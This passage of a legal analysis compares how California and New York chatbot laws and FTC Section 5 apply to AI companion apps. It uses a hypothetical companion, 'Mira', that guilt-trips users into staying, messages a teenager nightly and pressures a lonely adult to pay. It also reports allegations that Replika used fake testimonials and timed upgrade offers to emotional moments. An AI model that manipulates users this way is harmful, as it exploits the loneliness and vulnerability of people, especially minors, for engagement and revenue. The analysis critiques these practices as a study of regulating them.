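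Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children can sue for actual harm, but the law sets no minimum award, whereas SB 243 sets one of $1,000. A financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

SB 1119 repeals SB 243's rules for known minors on January 1, 2027, but most of the replacement rules start on July 1. This appears to leave a six-month gap in which California's chatbot laws would not require operators to send children break reminders, although the general AI notice and the crisis protocol would still apply.

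### New York's ban on unsafe features for minors

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on October 28, 2026, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The law bans 12 features in chatbots that minors use. A chatbot may not suggest that it is alive or has human emotions, imply a personal relationship with the user, make emotional appeals, flatter them, or ask uninvited questions about their feelings. It also may not use personal information that the user shared in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. Unlike California's law, S9051B does not let parents switch this memory back on.

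An operator may provide these features only if it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor, so it can't avoid the ban by not knowing its users' ages. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, compensation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Because S9051B does not require proof that anyone was harmed, it is far easier to apply than the EU's manipulation bans.

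Ten other states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all of these laws require AI disclosure and crisis protocols, and that Connecticut's also forbids offering minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions.

### The state laws applied to Mira

In version 1, where an adult stays for ten extra minutes, the operator has not violated New York's Article 47 or California's SB 243 if it gives the required notices and has a crisis protocol. She would leave long before a three-hour reminder appeared. From January 2027, the guilt appeal is unlawful in New York unless the operator has checked her age, even though she is an adult. From July 2027, California requires an operator that doesn't check ages to give her the children's protections.

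In version 2, the laws now in force would do little for the 15-year-old. In California, he could sue if the operator knew his age, failed to send break reminders and injured him as a result, but the nightly guilt appeals do not themselves violate the law. In New York, the same messages will violate S9051B from January, because "I'll just sit here in the dark until you come back" suggests human emotion, implies a relationship and makes an emotional appeal. The attorney general would not have to prove that Mira caused his problems at school.

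In California, the default time limits should interrupt his use from July 2027. Mira's messages would be evidence that the operator's measures had failed, but the operator could still argue that the measures were reasonable. His parents could sue on his behalf, but a court might not consider lost sleep and falling grades serious emotional distress.

The largest gap is in Version 3. "If I mattered to you, you'd upgrade" closely matches the purchase requests on SB 1119's list, but the user is an adult. If the operator has verified his age, none of the four laws prohibits the sales pressure. The crisis protocols don't apply because he has expressed loneliness, not thoughts of suicide. He would have to rely on consumer protection law.

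### Free speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that SB 243's original limit on encouraging engagement would have to survive strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for limits on speech. To pass that test, the state would need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. The group doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting how all users, "especially adults", experience chatbots. It also called the crisis protocol requirement vague.

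The California Assembly Judiciary Committee thought the AI notice would probably survive a court challenge, because courts are more lenient toward rules requiring companies to disclose plain facts. It was less sure about the reports, because a federal appeals court had blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. The draft of SB 243 similarly required operators to count what users said about suicide. The enacted version requires operators to count their own referrals instead, which is probably safer from a challenge.

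The 2027 laws again restrict what a chatbot may say. Limiting the restrictions to minors avoids the objection about adults and strengthens the state's claim to a compelling interest. It doesn't fix vagueness, and S9051B is more open to that challenge than the other law. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a homework helper that tells a student "I think your second paragraph is stronger" might be giving a personal opinion, which the law bans. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill, defended it by pointing to the death of Adam Raine. "We cannot look New York parents in the eyes any longer", he said, and tell them that legislators are not taking their children's safety seriously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New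 Restrictions in NY Bill*. Children's safety is a strong reason to legislate, but a ban on flattery may still not be narrow enough.

### Age checks, small firms and conflicting rules

TechNet called age verification intrusive and costly when it opposed SB 243. At the time, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee could answer that the bill did not require it, but both 2027 laws make age checks hard to avoid. They do limit the loss of privacy. New York requires operators to offer more than one method, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and generally to delete the data at once. California's app signal gives the operator an age bracket instead of a birth date. Adults still have to prove their age if they want a companion with a full memory and personality.

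The American Innovators Network argued that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on startups. The final law partly addresses this objection, since its $500 million threshold probably exempts most dedicated companion apps from audits until 2032. Their developers must still check ages, assess risks and build parental controls. Because of the exemption, the companies whose products most resemble Mira may face the least outside scrutiny.

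Differences between states add to the cost. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse reports growing concern about a patchwork of rules. An operator can satisfy both California's and New York's rules by following the stricter one on each point, and SB 1119 lets operators reuse risk assessments and audits that they carried out under similar laws. But a company that wants to offer California teenagers a memory feature with parental consent would need a different product for New York.

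A federal law could replace these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Levy wrote in October 2026 that Congress was doing little to regulate AI. That month, eight states sued OpenAI under their general consumer protection laws, which protect adults as well as children, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

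## Deceptive and unfair practices: the Replika complaint and the FTC inquiry

None of the four state laws protects the lonely adult in version 3 from Mira's sales pressure, but a much older federal law might. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, regardless of the product or the customer's age. Injured users cannot sue under Section 5, although they can under California's SB 243. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces Section 5, usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, but it can order the company to stop and seek penalties if the company disobeys.

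### What makes a practice deceptive

The FTC's policy statement on deception (1983) lists three elements. First, a claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, it must be likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, so a bakery that sells Danish pastry is not liable just because a few people believe that all of it comes from Denmark. Third, it must be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people choose or do about the product.

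When a company targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. The examples in its policy statement on deception include children and terminally ill people, who may be especially ready to believe in a cure. The FTC would probably judge an advertisement aimed at people with depression in the same way.

The FTC does not have to show that anyone was fooled. It presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. A disclaimer in small print may not correct a misleading headline, and if a company attracts a customer by deception, telling the truth later may not help it. But the FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers do not take seriously.

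### What makes a practice unfair

A practice can be unfair even if it involves no false statements. *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) quotes the statutory test, under which the FTC "shall have no authority" to call a practice unfair unless it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

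The FTC had explained these conditions in a 1980 policy statement. Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. Emotional harm "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair", although a footnote allows for extreme cases with clear, tangible injury. For comparison, the footnote cites a federal law that bans debt collectors from making harassing late-night calls. Under another footnote, a small harm to many people can be substantial. The EU guidelines, by contrast, require a significant effect on individuals.

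The FTC normally expects customers to avoid injury by going elsewhere if they are dissatisfied, but it steps in when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice. In one case, a company's salesmen dismantled people's furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners bought parts or services. In another, a dance studio used teams of salesmen who put emotional pressure on customers and would not let them leave the room until they signed a contract. The dance studio is probably the closest of the statement's examples to a companion that pleads with people to stay, although a chatbot can't physically stop them from leaving. The FTC concedes that "undue influence" is hard to define, and says it acts only against "substantial coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury.

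The benefits an operator can cite depend on which practice the FTC challenges. If the FTC challenged a companion app as a whole, the operator could point to the users who find comfort in it, but if it challenged only the guilt appeals, the operator would have to explain what good those appeals do. That would be difficult, since the wellness app Flourish produced no manipulative farewells in the Harvard audit.

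### Why false advertising is easier to prove

Suppose an operator advertises that its app relieves depression but has no good evidence for this. Advertisers must have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them, so the FTC can ask the operator for its evidence. The FTC can presume that the claim matters to customers, and it does not need to find a user whose depression got worse.

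To challenge emotional design as unfair, the FTC has to trace an injury to the design, explain why users could not avoid the injury by closing the app, and show that the benefits do not outweigh the harm. Research on companions offers little proof of such an injury so far, and there is little precedent for such a case. TechFreedom (2022), a technology policy group, observed that the FTC "has very rarely actually litigated" theories based on subjective harm.

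### The complaint against Replika's maker

On January 28, 2025, the advocacy groups Tech Justice Law Project, Young People's Alliance and Encode asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the maker of Replika. Encode says the complaint covers both deceptive and unfair practices. Its claims are allegations, and some would be much easier to prove than others.

**Health and relationship claims.** Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* alleges that Luka advertised therapeutic and emotional benefits without clinical validation, including relief from loneliness and relationship difficulties. Other advertisements allegedly made unsupported claims about language learning and financial coaching. The groups cite the advertisements themselves and scientific studies that they say Luka misrepresented. These allegations fit the deception test well because the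 FTC could compare each advertisement with the study behind it. A vague promise of a caring friend would be harder to challenge than a specific promise to treat anxiety.

The groups also allege that Luka's advertisements used testimonials from users who did not exist, and displayed real people's social media handles to make the testimonials look genuine. Fake testimonials are deceptive even if the app works. This is probably the simplest allegation to check, since the FTC could ask Luka who the customers were.

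The groups argue that Replika's human-like design leads users into unhealthy attachments that harm their mental health, finances and social lives, and that young and neurodivergent people are at particular risk. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) describes two of the sales techniques alleged in the complaint. A companion sends a blurred "romantic" image, and a user who taps it gets an offer for the premium version. Companions also suggest upgrading during emotionally or sexually charged parts of a conversation.

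The Tech Justice Law Project presents Replika's design as deceptive. Chow reports that Luka's own advertisements boasted that users forget they are talking to software. This would make it awkward for Luka to reply that users know what Replika is and that no reasonable person could be confused.

The design could also be unfair, but the FTC would then have to show an injury. Chow cites a 2023 study in which Replika companions gave users "presents" and started conversations about confessing love, and users became attached in as little as two weeks. Other studies he cites reported addiction and increased social anxiety, but noted that the apps could also support people. Attachment alone is not an injury. Financial loss is easier to measure, though Luka could answer that anyone can decline to pay for a blurred picture. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), published after the complaint, found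 reviews in which users accused Replika of exploiting emotional vulnerability through its marketing and features. The FTC could use such reviews to find witnesses, but not to show how common the experience is.

Luka did not respond to TIME's requests for comment on the complaint. In 2024, its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had answered earlier criticism by saying that a company can't account for "every single possible thing that people say in chat", and that the technology had improved a lot. That is a reasonable defense of a strange reply in a conversation, but it doesn't explain a fake testimonial.

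### What followed the complaint

Anyone can ask the FTC to investigate a company, but the agency does not have to act. It appears to have taken no public action against Luka by December 2026. FTC investigations are usually confidential, so this does not prove that the agency ignored the complaint. Italy fined Luka later in 2025, but under data protection law.

The complaint's timing may not have helped, since the groups filed it eight days after President Trump took office and the new FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was skeptical of regulating emotional influence. In a September 2024 statement on targeted advertising, which Chow quotes, Ferguson wrote that regulators should avoid creating "categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". That view makes a case about emotional design less likely, but it doesn't hinder one about false health claims.

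### The FTC's study of companion chatbots

On September 11, 2025, the FTC announced a study of companion chatbots and their effects on children and teenagers. It sent 6(b) orders, which are compulsory demands for information, to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI, but not to Luka.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days from the date of service to file sworn answers, mostly covering the period since January 2022. The questions include:

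- **Monetizing engagement:** how each companion makes money, whether the company has linked revenue to the amount of use, and which features lengthen conversations. Companies must report daily minutes for the median user and at the 95th percentile. The second figure is useful because the average could hide a small group of very heavy users.
- **Designing characters:** how the company creates, approves and withdraws characters, and which design choices it made to compete with rivals. It must also describe the system prompts, or standing instructions, behind the 25 most popular characters in each age group.
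- **Testing for harm:** which negative effects the company looked for before and after release, and why it rejected any safety measure that it had considered.
- **Protecting minors:** how the company enforces age limits, how it decided whether to allow sexual conversations, and how often such conversations occur in each age group.

The answers could help settle what causes manipulative farewells. If a character's instructions tell it to resist goodbyes, the FTC should be able to see that. Records of rejected safety measures would also show what a company knew about the risks.

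The FTC can go to court if a company fails to comply with a 6(b) order, and companies can petition the agency to narrow or cancel one (DLA Piper, 2025). A 6(b) study usually ends in a staff report, like the one the FTC (2025) issued on partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. The agency reports confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so readers may not learn which company's chatbot did what. The study cannot end in a fine or an order to redesign a chatbot because it is not a law enforcement investigation, but its findings can influence later enforcement and legislation.

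The three commissioners voted unanimously for the study. Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* notes that all were Republicans because President Trump had removed the two Democrats earlier that year. Ferguson said the FTC wanted to protect children while keeping the United States ahead in AI. In *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak Regarding Issuance of Section 6(b) Orders*, Holyoak (2025) was concerned by reports that employees had warned their companies about inadequate protection for young users. Meador (2025) came closest to threatening enforcement. In *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, he called chatbots "products like any other" and wrote that the FTC "should not hesitate to act" if later investigations found violations. The commissioners focused on children, but the order requests data on users of all ages, and the FTC resolution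 behind it also mentions elderly people as vulnerable consumers.

As of December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published findings from the study or brought a case based on it. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the agency is also conducting a separate investigation, begun in 2026, of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, and has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards.

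### The two tests applied to Mira

In version 1, "I'll just sit here in the dark until you come back" is false, because Mira has no body. The message may be material, since it affects how long the user stays. But a reasonable adult who knows that Mira is an AI would probably not believe it, even if it makes her feel guilty. An unfairness case would be weak too. The FTC could add up small harms across many users, but it does not pursue trivial ones. Some users will also have enjoyed the time, and any of them could have closed the app.

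In version 2, unfairness is the better theory. Months of lost sleep are a health risk, and the nightly messages somewhat resemble the late-night calls that debt collectors are barred from making. The operator would say that the boy or his parents could have deleted the app. The FTC could answer that a 15-year-old is easier to pressure and that his parents may not have known about the messages. It can also treat widely shared public policy as evidence of injury, and 12 states now have companion chatbot laws. The FTC would still have to show that Mira's messages, rather than something else in his life, caused the harm or were likely to cause it.

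Version 3 is the strongest case because the operator advertised the app as a way to relieve depression. If the operator had no sound evidence for that claim, the advertisement is deceptive, and the FTC need not prove that the man bought a subscription or felt worse. The operator might point out that the FTC is cautious about bringing deception cases over cheap, frequently purchased products that customers can easily judge for themselves. But customers would find it hard to judge whether the app relieved their depression, since people can get better or worse for many other reasons.

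"If I mattered to you, you'd upgrade" is a closer call. The price of a subscription is a financial injury, and it could be substantial if many users paid because of similar pressure. The man's loneliness makes him more susceptible, as illness did for the cancer patients who bought fraudulent cures in another of the 1980 statement's examples. But he could refuse, and one manipulative sentence is much less coercive than dismantling a customer's furnace. The FTC would have a better case if the operator's records showed that Mira timed her sales pitches for his worst evenings.

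### A general standard or specific rules?

Critics of case-by-case enforcement say that it is slow and leaves companies guessing. The Replika complaint supports the first criticism, since it has had no public result after almost two years. On the second, an operator can learn from the FTC's policy statements how to advertise a companion, but not how many clingy messages the law allows. Enforcement priorities can also change. In December 2025, the FTC reopened its case against Rytr, whose AI tool wrote customer reviews, and set aside the order it had obtained.

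A policy statement on AI companions could give operators more guidance. TechFreedom suggested that the FTC develop its ideas about subjective harm in such a statement, after public comment, although it preferred individual cases to broad rules. The FTC proposed a policy statement on chatbots in July 2026, but it concerns political bias, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026).

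The main argument for a general standard is that it reaches designs no legislature foresaw. Congress chose broad wording on purpose, because defining every unfair practice would be "an endless task", according to a 1914 congressional report quoted in the FTC's unfairness statement. In 2024 the FTC applied the ban on unfair or deceptive acts, which dates from 1938, to NGL, an anonymous messaging app that it said was unfairly marketed to minors. NGL offered a paid subscription to users who wanted to know who had messaged them, which exploits curiosity much as "I want to say one more thing" does. FTC officials from both parties have also agreed that AI gets no special treatment. Lina Khan, Ferguson's Democratic predecessor, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books" when the FTC announced a group of AI cases in 2024, and Meador made a similar point in a statement a year later.

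Laws written specifically for chatbots also have drawbacks. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that many state bills copy ineffective social media rules, and prefers targeted safeguards against documented harms.

The general standard seems good enough for false advertising, where the FTC has clear tests and can find most of the evidence in the advertisements. It is much less useful against emotional design. Section 5 may well cover a companion that pleads with lonely people every night, but operators have little reason to change their products until an agency brings such a case and a court agrees. New York's ban for minors avoids that wait because it names the banned features and doesn't require proof of injury. For adults, the first answers on emotional design may come from the states, such as the eight that sued OpenAI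 in October under their own consumer protection laws.
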